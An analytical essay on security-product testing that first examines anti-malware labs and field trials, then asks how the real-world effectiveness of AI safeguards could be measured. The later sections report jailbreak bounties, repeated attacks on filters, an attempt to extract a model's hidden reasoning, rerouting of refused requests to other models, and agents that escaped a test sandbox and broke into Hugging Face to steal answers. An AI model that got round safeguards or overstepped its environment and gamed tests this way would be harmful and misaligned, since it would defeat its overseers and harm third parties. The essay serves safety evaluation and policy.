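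When scores are near 100%, a small drop from one kind of test to another can mean that a product misses a much larger share of attacks. In AV-TEST's *13 security products in an endurance test*, EnigmaSoft's product caught 99.9% of a reference set of malware and 98.1% in the real-world test. It therefore missed 1.9% in the real-world test, 19 times the 0.1% it missed in the reference set.

The choice of test also affects which product comes first. AV-Comparatives' *Summary Report 2025* gives Norton the gold award for protection against malware from live web addresses, but Norton was not among the top three in the Malware Protection Test, where the malware arrives on removable drives or over a network. Another test used 15 targeted attacks, like those a skilled intruder might aim at one victim. ESET and Bitdefender blocked all 15, and Norton blocked 13. ESET won no medal in either of the other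 two protection tests.

### Why false positives count

A product could get full marks in any of these tests by blocking everything, so testers also run harmless files and count how many the product flags.

False positives can reduce protection as well as annoy users. Suppose someone opens two malicious files and 1,000 unfamiliar harmless ones in a year. A product that catches all malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files would raise 12 alarms, ten of them false. After a few false alarms, the user may start to click "Allow" out of habit and let through one of the two real threats.

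Assistouest's *Microsoft Defender review* reproduces results from a September 2025 Malware Protection Test. The page attributes the results to AV-TEST, but the test's name and date match AV-Comparatives' test.

| Product | Detected by scanning | Stopped after the lab ran the missed files | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 99.3% | 100% | 46 |
| Microsoft | 97.9% | 100% | 27 |
| ESET | 98.3% | 100% | 10 |
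| Kaspersky | 98.1% | 99.99% | 3 |

Kaspersky ranks last of the four on protection because it let through about one malicious file in 10,000. But McAfee raised 15 times as many false alarms as Kaspersky. Most customers would probably be better off with Kaspersky, at least on these figures.

In the appendix to its *Anti-Virus Comparative* (2016), AV-Comparatives rejected some vendors' argument that false alarms on rarely used files should not count, because a product with many of them is also more likely to flag common files. It did allow ten false alarms before lowering scores. Under its current rule for business products, described in the *Business Security Test March-April 2026*, a product can miss one attack in ten and still earn approval, but it must not raise a single false alarm on common business software. The imbalance makes some sense, since malware may reach only a few customers,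 while a false alarm on a popular program can stop work at many companies at once.

### Fifty laptops in Montreal

Even whole-product tests don't involve real users. Researchers in Montreal tried to fix this by borrowing the design of a clinical trial, in which patients take a medicine at home and doctors check on them. *Evaluating Anti-Virus Products with Field Studies* (Lalonde-Lévesque, Davis and colleagues, 2012) describes the trial, which ran from October 2011 to April 2012 and followed 50 people for four months each.

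Every participant got an identical Windows 7 laptop with Titanium Maximum Security, Trend Micro's top product for home users. They could use the laptop however they liked, but could not install another anti-virus product, replace the operating system or remove the researchers' monitoring software. Once a month they brought it in for a check-up of one or two hours. While they filled in a questionnaire, a technician ran diagnostic tools to look for malware the product had missed.

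The researchers bought the laptops for $375 each and sold them to the participants for $350, partly so that people would treat them as their own. They paid each participant up to $400 for attending the check-ups. Including a student's wages and a phone, the trial cost $23,250, not counting the researchers' time or the software licences, which the vendor provided.

Trend Micro's product made 95 distinct detections on 19 of the 50 laptops, with 28 on a single laptop. At least 17 of the 95 files had arrived on a USB stick or external drive, so a test that only visits web addresses would not have covered that route.

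The researchers found 20 suspected misses on 12 laptops during the check-ups. One participant phoned them before a check-up because a program using the name AV Security Scanner repeatedly displayed warnings that the laptop was infected. The program also shut down every application except the web browsers and prompted for payment details, but it had removed itself by the time the laptop reached the lab.

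After closer inspection, the researchers classified the 20 suspect files as one definite piece of malware, one possible one, nine pieces of adware (software that shows unwanted advertising), seven other unwanted programs and two clean files. The adware consisted of toolbars and other browser add-ons that users had installed without realising. These changed the home page, redirected searches or displayed advertisements.

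### What counted as an infection

The best-known result of the trial is that 20% of users got infected despite having protection. It comes from *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013), which excluded the two clean files and counted 18 threats on 10 laptops. But 16 of those 18 were adware or unwanted programs. The table applies different definitions to the original classification. Its last column is detections divided by detections plus misses.

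| What counts as a miss | Misses | Users affected | Share of threats caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every suspect file | 20 | 12 (24%) | 95/115 = 83% |
| Everything except the clean files | 18 | 10 (20%) | 95/113 = 84% |
| Adware, and definite or possible malware | 11 | Not published | 95/106 = 90% |
| Definite or possible malware | 2 | At most 2 (4%) | 95/97 = 98% |
| Definite malware | 1 | 1 (2%) | 95/96 = 99% |

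A vendor could therefore say that 2% of users were infected and a critic could say 24%, both using the same data.

The researchers returned to the data in a journal article, *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018). They put the product's efficacy at 83%, counting all 20 suspect files as misses. They had reclassified these files as 12 unwanted programs, seven pieces of adware and one fake anti-virus program. Counting only the adware and the fake anti-virus program as misses raised efficacy to 92% and lowered the share of infected users to 12%. The researchers cited laboratory scores of 99% from PC Security Labs and 98% from AV-Comparatives, and concluded that the product protected people less well in real use.

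This comparison is weaker than it looks. The article describes the laboratory scores as covering the same product and period, but its references for them date from 2013, and one reviews products on Windows 8, which Microsoft released after the trial ended. The article also gives the Trend Micro product as OfficeScan 8.0, which is not the one in the earlier papers. It reports 20 threats on 10 laptops, but the 2013 paper reached 10 laptops by leaving out the two clean files.

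The definition of malware matters more than any of these discrepancies. Testers want files that everyone agrees are malicious, so they exclude adware and unwanted programs, according to a conference talk by Stewart and Stelzhammer (2015). If the same programs are excluded from the Montreal misses, the product caught about 98% of threats, the same as in the laboratory. Even months later, Trend Micro's product detected none of the 19 files that the researchers had kept, which suggests that the vendor did not consider them malicious. The gap between 92% and 98% may therefore reflect the definition of malware more than the product's performance.

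There may still have been a real gap that the trial could not detect. HijackThis, the tool used to find 18 of the 20 suspected misses, lists browser add-ons and programs that run at startup. It is good at finding toolbars but probably much worse at finding malware built to hide. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overlooked some infections and that some of the 95 detections may have been false positives.

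Trend Micro helped fund the work, according to the 2018 article. The published conclusion was unflattering to the company, so there is little sign that the funding made it more favorable. But one trial of one product can't show whether its competitors would have done better or worse.

### Microsoft's data from customers' machines

Comparing products required far more than 50 users. *Are They Real?* (Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, 2016) used data that Microsoft already collected. One source was the Malicious Software Removal Tool, which Microsoft distributes through Windows Update to clean common malware off computers. If the tool finds an active infection on a computer that already has an anti-virus product, that product has failed to block it. The other source was Microsoft's own Defender.

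Comparing products by infection counts alone would be unfair, because customers who encounter twice as much malware will have twice as many infections even if the products are equally good. A fair comparison needs an estimate of what would have happened without protection. Few Windows 10 machines are unprotected, because Defender normally switches itself on when no other product is running, but Defender's record of the malware it encounters can be used instead, since it shows roughly what would have reached an unprotected machine.

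Suppose malware reaches 10% of machines that run Defender in some period, and the removal tool finds infections on 1% of similar machines that run product A. Product A has stopped about nine attacks in ten, because (10 − 1)/10 = 90%. Medical researchers estimate vaccine efficacy in much the same way.

The substitute is imperfect. People who pay for an anti-virus product may use their computers differently from people who keep Defender. The removal tool also looks only for malware that Microsoft has chosen to include, so it misses anything Microsoft has overlooked. Microsoft's part in the study is also a concern, because it makes one of the competing products. One of the four researchers worked there, and another had led its anti-malware work.

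The main finding was that product rankings could change with users' age, gender or socio-economic status, because different people encounter different malware. In another study, of three million devices, some of the same researchers found that men, especially young men, encountered more malware overall. Women were slightly more likely to encounter adware, and older users were more likely to encounter ransomware and fake anti-virus programs.

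The mix of threats that users meet can reverse a ranking. Suppose product A stops 99% of Trojans and 90% of adware, while product B stops 97% of both. If 90% of the threats are Trojans and the rest are adware, A stops 98.1% overall and B stops 97%. If the threats are split equally, A stops only 94.5% and B still stops 97%. A laboratory that publishes one ranking for everybody is therefore assuming a particular mix, perhaps unintentionally.

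### What opens the gap

**Users take risks that testers don't.** In Montreal, 12 of the 14 people who said they used file-sharing networks met at least one threat, compared with 11 of the other 36. Seven of the nine computer experts, who had all set up a home network, built a web page and installed an operating system, met a threat, compared with 16 of the other 41 people. The groups are small, so the size of these differences is very uncertain. The researchers suggest that experts may be overconfident, more willing to take risks, or online for longer.

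A laboratory score can understate protection for people who heed warnings. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test July-October 2024* explains that when a product asks what to do, the tester always chooses "Allow", and the product must still protect the computer. In Montreal, by contrast, 59% to 68% of users said each month that they read such messages and followed the advice.

Outdated software and anti-virus settings both affect the comparison. AV-Comparatives runs its live-address tests on a fully updated Windows computer, where many attacks fail before the anti-malware product has to do anything. The Montreal laptops had seven outdated applications on average, although people with more of them were not measurably more likely to meet a threat. But the researchers managed the anti-virus software from their own server, with daily updates and full scans. They intended this to be at least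 as good as ordinary protection, so the trial may have made the product look better than it would in most homes.

**Some malware affects many more people than the rest, but most tests count every miss equally.** Stewart and Stelzhammer gave an example of ten malware samples that had affected 6,566 people in total. A product that missed only the most common sample would score 90%, even though that sample accounted for 4,000 of the victims, or about 60%. Stewart, Blackbird and colleagues asked in *Does Prevalence Matter?* (2015), a paper from Microsoft and AV-Comparatives, whether vendors should lose more points for missing malware with more victims. AV-Comparatives then used Microsoft's data to re-score an existing static test in its *Customer Impact Report* (2015).

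Weights like these bring a score closer to the average customer's experience. But they depend on one company's view of which malware is common. They also give almost no importance to an attack written for a single victim, though a bank might care more about that attack than about the 4,000 infections.

**The samples may be too old.** The software engineer O'Callahan (2017) made much the same complaint as Cylance. Microsoft's product had caught 1,570 of 1,619 samples in one test, and O'Callahan guessed that the malware was already in somebody's database. The criticism fits static tests very well, as the WildList had shown. It applies less to tests with live addresses, but somebody still has to identify an address as malicious before the lab can visit it.

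### Imperva's 82 samples

Some tests that contradict the laboratories are no better than theirs. Late in 2012 the security company Imperva published *Assessing the Effectiveness of Antivirus Solutions*. It had submitted 82 new malware samples to VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with dozens of anti-virus engines, and reported that the engines initially detected fewer than 5% of them. Imperva, which sold other kinds of security, argued that companies were spending too much on anti-virus software for what they got.

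The anti-virus industry objected, among other things, that a sample of 82 files was too small. This was the weaker objection, because if the files are a fair random sample, chance alone can't explain a 5% score for a product that catches 95% of malware. Kosinar, in *AV Testing Exposed*, had pointed out that tens of millions of different malicious files appeared every year, but also accepted that some kinds of test need much smaller collections. AV-Comparatives used only 200 live addresses in early 2026.

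Imperva's real mistakes were in how it chose the files and ran the test. Its 82 files were not a random sample of the malware that users meet, so even an accurate score for them would have been a poor guide to protection. The VirusTotal engines it used scan a file without running it, and may have different settings from the product a customer buys. The customer's version could have blocked the web address the file came from or stopped the program after it started. VirusTotal warned against using its results to compare anti-virus products. A test that only scans files can miss much of the protection a product gives. In Panda's March 2026 results, nearly 12% of the malicious files got past the scan with an internet connection, but less than 1% got past the whole product.

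The Montreal researchers also used VirusTotal, but only as one source of evidence about whether a suspicious file was malicious, not to grade the product.

### The case for laboratory tests

Testers can defend their laboratory methods as fast, repeatable and fair. A laboratory can give 20 products the same malware on the same day, and repeat the test if a vendor disputes the result. The Montreal researchers could not rerun their participants' four months with a different product. Laboratory work also costs less and gives more detail about particular behaviour, and the researchers called clinical trials a complement to it.

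A fair comparison in the field would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a product that stops 98% of threats from one that stops 96%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,100 threats per product. The Montreal users met about 2.3 threats each, counting every suspected miss. At that rate, each product would need roughly 500 users, at a cost of about $230,000. Testing the 19 products that AV-Comparatives covered in 2025 would cost more than $4 million, and the results would arrive after the vendors had updated every product many times. More automation would reduce the cost, and using data that a company already collects, as Microsoft does, would reduce it much further.

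A laboratory can also test products against attacks that few customers have met so far. None of the 50 people in Montreal was likely to attract a skilled intruder in four months, and the researchers did not set out to study targeted attacks. AV-Comparatives could carry out 15 targeted attacks itself and see which products failed.

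## What would show how well AI safeguards work in real use?

For an AI safeguard, the equivalent of the Montreal trial's result would be the share of harmful requests that it blocks in real use. No developer seems to publish this figure. Developers can count the requests they block, although some of those are harmless. Counting all the harmful requests people make is much harder, because some go unnoticed.

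Suppose people make 10,000 harmful requests to Larch in a month. Its safeguards block 9,000, and the developer later discovers 100 of the 1,000 that got through. Using its own records, the developer would calculate a block rate of 9,000/9,100, or about 99%, when the true rate is 90%. If it had discovered fewer of the misses, the calculated rate would be even higher.

### Counting the requests

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a customer who used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The filters let it through because the proposal focused on weakening the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Whether the filters should have blocked it depends on who was asking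 and why, which can't be determined from the text alone.

Harm can also come from requests that look innocent individually. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks the invented people exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Someone counting harmful uses could record this as one or as 2.36 million.

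Counting blocked requests can also mislead when users retry. Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to a Chinese municipal security service, but after more prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target. If that took two tries, the safeguard blocked half of the requests but completely failed to stop the user. Counting people or projects would make more sense than counting requests.

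Outsiders can't do any of this counting, because the conversations are on the developers' servers. Even a developer's own records are incomplete. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store what they send. One platform used such a service to hide the work of dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic's filter blocked every exchange about a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, so by that measure it worked perfectly. But the platform's developer had set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and the research continued. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found that attackers may use different models at different stages. A request that one company counts as blocked may therefore have succeeded with another company's model.

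### Two hundred attempts

A laboratory success rate usually describes one attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate and 200 attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
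|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same prompt 200 times to a filter that always returns the same result amounts to one attempt, so the chance of success stays at 1%. Differences between attackers also lower the chance of at least one success. If half of them succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never do, the average is still 1%, but only about 49% of attackers get through in 200 attempts.

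Learning, by contrast, raises an attacker's overall chance of success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success in the first 100 and a 3% chance in the next 100, the attacker has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's misuse report describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Nearly all failed. The company then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked, so the trial run's low average success rate was a poor guide to how often the larger campaign would succeed.

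A developer can reduce the number of attempts by banning accounts. If Larch's developer bans an attacker after 20 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 18%. But if the attacker opens nine more accounts, it returns to 87%. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator was back within days.

### Misuse reports and banned accounts

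Developers' misuse reports are good evidence that particular failures happen and of how people cause them, but poor evidence of how often they happen. Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse". The closest the report comes to a systematic count is a sweep of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions. The sweep found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but the report gives no block rate for them.

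Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. About two-thirds of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. However, Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and busier attackers probably leave more detail. The figures also cover only accounts that were caught, so they can't show what successful evaders do.

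Totals of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), compared with 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Misuse probably didn't grow sixteenfold, because the company also bans accounts for breaking its terms or regional restrictions, and one organisation can open thousands of accounts. Detection may also have improved. The company reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about one for every nine or ten appeals, compared with about one in 35 a year earlier. That may point to more mistaken bans, but most people who lost an account didn't appeal.

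### Bounties, competitions and replayed conversations

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000.

A winning entry proves that a universal jailbreak existed on that date, but an unclaimed reward is much weaker evidence that none did. The reward may have gone unclaimed because few skilled people tried, they spent little time on it, or they could have earned more elsewhere. An outsider would need to know at least how many people took part and how many hours they worked to interpret an unclaimed reward. The original programme put all prompts, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, so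 participants couldn't supply this information.

The organisers of a public attack competition can log every attempt, so they can calculate what share succeed. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, which is strong evidence that a motivated crowd will get past the safeguards. But the competition doesn't show how often attacks succeed in real use, because the organisers chose the targets and people who compete for a prize aren't a representative sample of people who misuse AI.

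Developers can also build a test from real traffic, by giving a new model the opening of an old conversation and grading how it continues. The test then uses real users' wording, which matters because Hsu and Arnesen found that models can behave differently in safety tests than in comparable real use. But a replay can't show how the user would have responded to the new model. If the old model helped someone immediately and the new one refused, that person might have rephrased the request five times. Replays also leave out attacks that nobody tried on the old models.

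### Jailbreaks that never enter a count

All these sources leave out jailbreaks that someone found but never managed to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this happens often. Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in a model from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and, in October 2025, emailed the address the company gave for such problems. The email included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

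According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For biological, chemical and nuclear topics, a researcher had to apply to a bounty programme and sign an NDA that covered even flaws the company had since fixed. It was unclear whether the researcher could warn another developer whose model had the same flaw. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relied instead on buttons in its product, which let users complain about an answer but not describe the method that produced it.

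Publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers, so developers have a reason for secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but want the secrecy to end after a fix or a set period, except for governments and other affected developers, who could be told sooner. They also want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports all year round, grade them by one standard and notify every affected company. It would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long the fixes took. They model this on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process.

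The clearinghouse would produce the best public numbers available, but a count of jailbreaks partly measures how hard people look. A developer that welcomed reports could appear less safe than one that ignored its email. The count also depends on what makes two jailbreaks different. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, found "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks in two of four models by combining simple public techniques, and another tester might group them into a handful. The time a developer takes to fix a flaw would be a fairer comparison. (FAR.AI tests models for developers, so Gleave has some interest in a larger role for outside testers.)

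Grading the severity of a flaw is also difficult. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's launch, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public altogether. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported that the flaw's severity was still in dispute.

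After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. In one example, a hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to find a software flaw called Log4Shell. This would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. So a severity score can go out of date even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same.

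### Incident reports required by law

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The limit drops to 24 hours when an incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt (McGuireWoods, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

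These laws will provide little information about safeguards, because they mostly count incidents that caused harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak that gave someone complete instructions for a weapon would apparently not qualify unless harm followed.

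The first big test of SB 53's reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal hacking tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. About 700 agents took part. At a hearing in August, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the state receives no reports, it could therefore be because no incidents happened, none met the threshold, or nobody reported those that did.

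The reports can be brief. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, they must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries, but it will combine the reports and remove the names, so a buyer won't be able to connect an incident with a certified product.

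*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader working definition that includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, so a serious jailbreak that a developer caught in time could count. This definition would give the state many more events to learn from, but it still would not provide the total needed to calculate a rate.

### When the user is the attacker

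The people in Montreal wanted the anti-virus product to work, so they had a reason to help the researchers check it. Someone who has just talked an AI system into helping with a crime won't volunteer to have the conversation checked. A missed virus also stays on the victim's computer, where a second program may find it, whereas the user takes a harmful answer away and any damage happens where the developer can't see it.

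The comparison works better for prompt injection. If a planted instruction in an email makes an AI agent forward someone's private files, that person is a victim and would probably be glad to help a researcher. A trial like the Montreal one, with volunteers and regular check-ups, seems feasible for these attacks.

For deliberate misuse, even an accurate field rate could mislead, because most harmful requests may come from people who are curious, careless or unskilled. Suppose a system blocks all 9,900 clumsy requests it receives but none of the 100 skilled ones. Its field rate is 99%, even though every skilled attacker gets through.

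The worst harms are also the rarest, so there are very few cases to count. A safeguard that fails one time in ten would still stop 30 serious attempts in a row about 4% of the time, so a perfect record over 30 attempts can't rule out a failure rate near 10%. Such a record offers little reassurance if a single successful attack could kill thousands of people. For these harms, the time or money an attacker needs to break the safeguard is probably a more useful measure than the average failure rate.

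### What a telemetry study would need

For scams, ordinary hacking and other common misuse, an average is still useful. Microsoft could study anti-virus products because its separate removal tool looked for infections they had missed. An AI study would need an equally independent check, with reviewers examining a random sample of conversations more slowly and thoroughly than the safeguards did, without knowing which ones had been blocked.

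If the review found 500 harmful requests and the safeguards had blocked 450 of them, the estimated block rate in real use would be 90%. That estimate would be too high if the review and the safeguards missed the same kinds of harmful requests. If the sample also contained 500 harmful requests that both missed, the true rate would be 450 out of 1,000, or 45%.

Testers could look for shared blind spots by sending disguised harmful requests through ordinary accounts and checking whether the review finds them. These requests would also reveal whether a developer had quietly left awkward conversations out of the sample.

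The sample would have to be very large. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a harmful request, finding 500 means reviewing about 50 million conversations. Software would have to do most of the reading, with people checking what it flagged. Reviewers could save work by examining every suspicious-looking conversation but only one in 1,000 of the rest. But each harmful request found among the rest would then count as 1,000, so one or two could change the whole result.

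Comparing developers would be harder still. Microsoft used Defender's records to estimate how much malware each group of customers would have met, but no AI developer can see what other developers' users attempt. Developers could at least use the same review software and the same definition of harm. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting results separately for each major way a developer offers a model, and including false-positive rates. Both would make comparisons more informative. Anthropic says it deliberately made Fable 5's hacking filters block more borderline requests than earlier models' filters did, which raises the number of blocks even if the number of harmful requests stays the same.

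Privacy is the biggest obstacle. Microsoft needed to know which malware was on a machine, but an AI study has to examine what people wrote, including things they may have told nobody else. The review could run inside each developer's systems and release only totals, leaving out very small numbers. Human checkers would see a few conversations with the names removed, although a conversation can identify someone even without names.

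The study would also depend on which records developers keep. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Any study should state how much traffic it could not examine, because the missing traffic isn't a random sample. After the May bans, users of the chikungunya platform continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. A consultant also used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. That system runs on local models, so no developer has any record of what its users ask.

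## Who pays for the tests, and who checks the testers?

Outsiders need a developer's permission to study AI safeguards in real use. Similarly, anti-malware testers get much of their income from the vendors whose products they judge.

### Where the money comes from

A test needs staff, machines and a steady supply of new malware, and few home users would pay for the results. Testers therefore combine several sources of income.

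| Who pays | What the money buys | What the payer has reason to want |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, as an entry fee | A place in a public test, with details of what its product missed | A test that suits its product |
| Vendor, for a logo | The right to show an award in advertising | An award that buyers respect and that it can count on winning |
| Vendor, for a commissioned test | A comparison with rivals it chooses | A win, or no publication |
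| Vendor, for consultancy | Early results and help in disputing them | Corrections in its own favour |
| Magazine | A ranking to print | A clear winner, quickly and cheaply |
| Corporate buyer, by subscription | A detailed report | An accurate answer about its own needs |

Logo fees give a testing lab its most obvious incentive to be lenient. Suppose a lab charges 20 vendors €4,000 each to enter a test, and another €6,000 to each one that passes and wants to use the logo. If ten pass and buy the logo, it earns €140,000. If it lowers the pass mark so that 18 do, it earns €188,000. Critics suspected the WildList's owner of a similar motive. But if everyone passes, the logo no longer helps vendors sell their products, so the lab has to stay fairly strict. Awards in several tiers loosen this constraint, because the lab can sell a logo to almost every entrant and still show which products did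 better.

The greater risk with commissioned tests is selective publication. The comparison that Sophos requested from MRG Effitas may have been accurate, but a vendor has no reason to publish a test it loses.

No well-documented case involves a lab selling a better score, although SE Labs reported that vendors had tried to buy one. In 2015 three labs punished Qihoo, whose business they presumably wanted. It probably helped that they acted together, so Qihoo couldn't simply take its product to one of the other two, as a vendor in Corrons and Zwienenberg's account took its product to another tester after failing a certification. The anti-malware record therefore gives little support to the idea that vendors' money decides individual results, and more to the narrower worry that a vendor with a choice of testers can pick an easy one.

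### A standards body with vendors in it

Harley (2010) admits in *AMTSOlutely fabulous* that the anti-virus industry long seemed keen to complain about bad tests but had little to say when testers asked what to do instead. After a workshop on testing in 2007, more than 40 security experts and testers met in January 2008 to set up AMTSO. That year it adopted nine principles, including that a test must not endanger the public, must be unbiased, and must use a method that fits its purpose. It later issued guidelines on subjects such as false positives, cloud-connected products and creating samples.

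Critics saw AMTSO as a club where vendors met to whine about tests. Harley, who worked for the vendor ESET, replied that a body without the industry's researchers would lack the people who knew most about the technology. AMTSO also tried to avoid becoming a clique of vendors by having an advisory board of people with no stake in promoting the industry. Others wanted AMTSO to police testing and were disappointed that, in 2010, it certified neither tests nor testers.

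The argument from expertise is good on technical questions, such as how to test a product that relies on the vendor's servers. It is weaker on questions of power, such as whether a vendor may refuse to be tested, because vendors know no more about fairness than anyone else and have more to gain from the answer.

AMTSO moved closer to policing tests in 2018, when it published its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions*. The standard sets the rules that a public test must follow before AMTSO will confirm it as compliant. It lists the 15 members of the working group "to demonstrate the openness and balance of the committee". Nine worked for vendors, two worked for test labs, and the other four came from AMTSO itself and from AppEsteem, a company that certifies other kinds of software.

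### What the standard requires

The tester must announce a plan between five business days and two months before the test. AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days, so the minimum is slightly over a week. The plan must cover the test's purpose, the types of threat, the method, the scoring and the source of the samples. The tester can give a range of up to three months instead of a start date, so a vendor that wanted a team on standby for the test would have to keep it there for much longer.

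A vendor may ask to be left out of a test, but the tester can refuse. The vendor can also become a "Participant" at no extra charge. It must then disclose any conflicts of interest, any feature it knows will interfere with testing, and any material difference between the tested product and the one customers receive. AMTSO uses the term "golden sample" for a version built to do well in tests and never given to ordinary users. In return for these disclosures, the vendor may check how the tester configured its product and publish comments on AMTSO's website, and the tester may reply once to each comment.

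If Qihoo had been a Participant, it would have had to disclose its engine swap. But the standard doesn't require any vendor to become a Participant. Qihoo could apparently also have put the swap on a list of disclosures that the tester must keep confidential.

**During the test**, no vendor, whether or not it is a Participant, may revise its product to influence the result. AMTSO gives features "tuned to apply to known testing environments" as an example. Ordinary updates are allowed. Read literally, the ban covers only changes made while the test is under way. Tencent updated its list of exempt programs to match the next month's speed test, so it may have made those changes too early to break this rule. Participants must disclose features that interfere with testing, which would include such a list, but other vendors don't have to.

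After the test, the tester must publish how the test was funded, how it got the products, which other services it sells to vendors, and any material conflicts of interest. AMTSO also considers it relevant if the tester knows a vendor had already seen some of the samples, so a WildList test run under these rules would have needed a prominent note about this.

Vendors have no automatic right to dispute a result. A tester may offer disputes to everyone, to Participants only, or only to clients who pay for consultancy. If access was limited and only some vendors took part, the tester has to state in the report which ones did. AMTSO is also lenient about commissioned tests. Whoever orders one may formally take the role of tester, with the lab as a subcontractor, and AMTSO only "encourages" disclosure when that party has supplied the samples.

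Vendors held a majority on the working group, but the standard gives them no veto. AMTSO promises to defend compliant tests in public and to argue for testers' access to every product. But the obligations fall more heavily on testers. A tester that skips a requirement can lose AMTSO's confirmation, while a vendor that declines to be a Participant avoids most of the disclosures and still appears in the test. This imbalance could reflect who wrote the rules, or simply that AMTSO confirms tests and not products. Confirmation covers only procedure, and AMTSO states that its standard does not assure the accuracy of any result.

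### The NSS Labs lawsuit

In September 2018, about five weeks before AMTSO adopted this version of the standard, the American tester NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET in federal court in California. NSS Labs alleged that vendors had used AMTSO to organise a boycott of testers that didn't follow the standard, and that vendors' licence terms blocked independent testing. A vendor acting alone may usually refuse to deal with a tester, but an agreement among competitors to refuse can break antitrust law.

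NSS Labs had a representative on the working group for earlier versions, and CrowdStrike and Symantec each had one on the group that finished version 1.1. The make-up of such a group can matter legally. Under the harshest US antitrust rule, some agreements are illegal whatever their effects, and a 2004 law exempts standards bodies from that rule only if their procedures include a balance of interests.

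In 2017, CrowdStrike asked a court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its product, but the court refused. The two companies settled in May 2019, and NSS Labs withdrew the results, conceding that it had tested the product without the proper configuration. That August, the judge dismissed NSS Labs's antitrust complaint but allowed it to file an amended one. NSS Labs dropped the case by the end of the year and closed in 2020. No court decided whether the vendors had agreed on a boycott.

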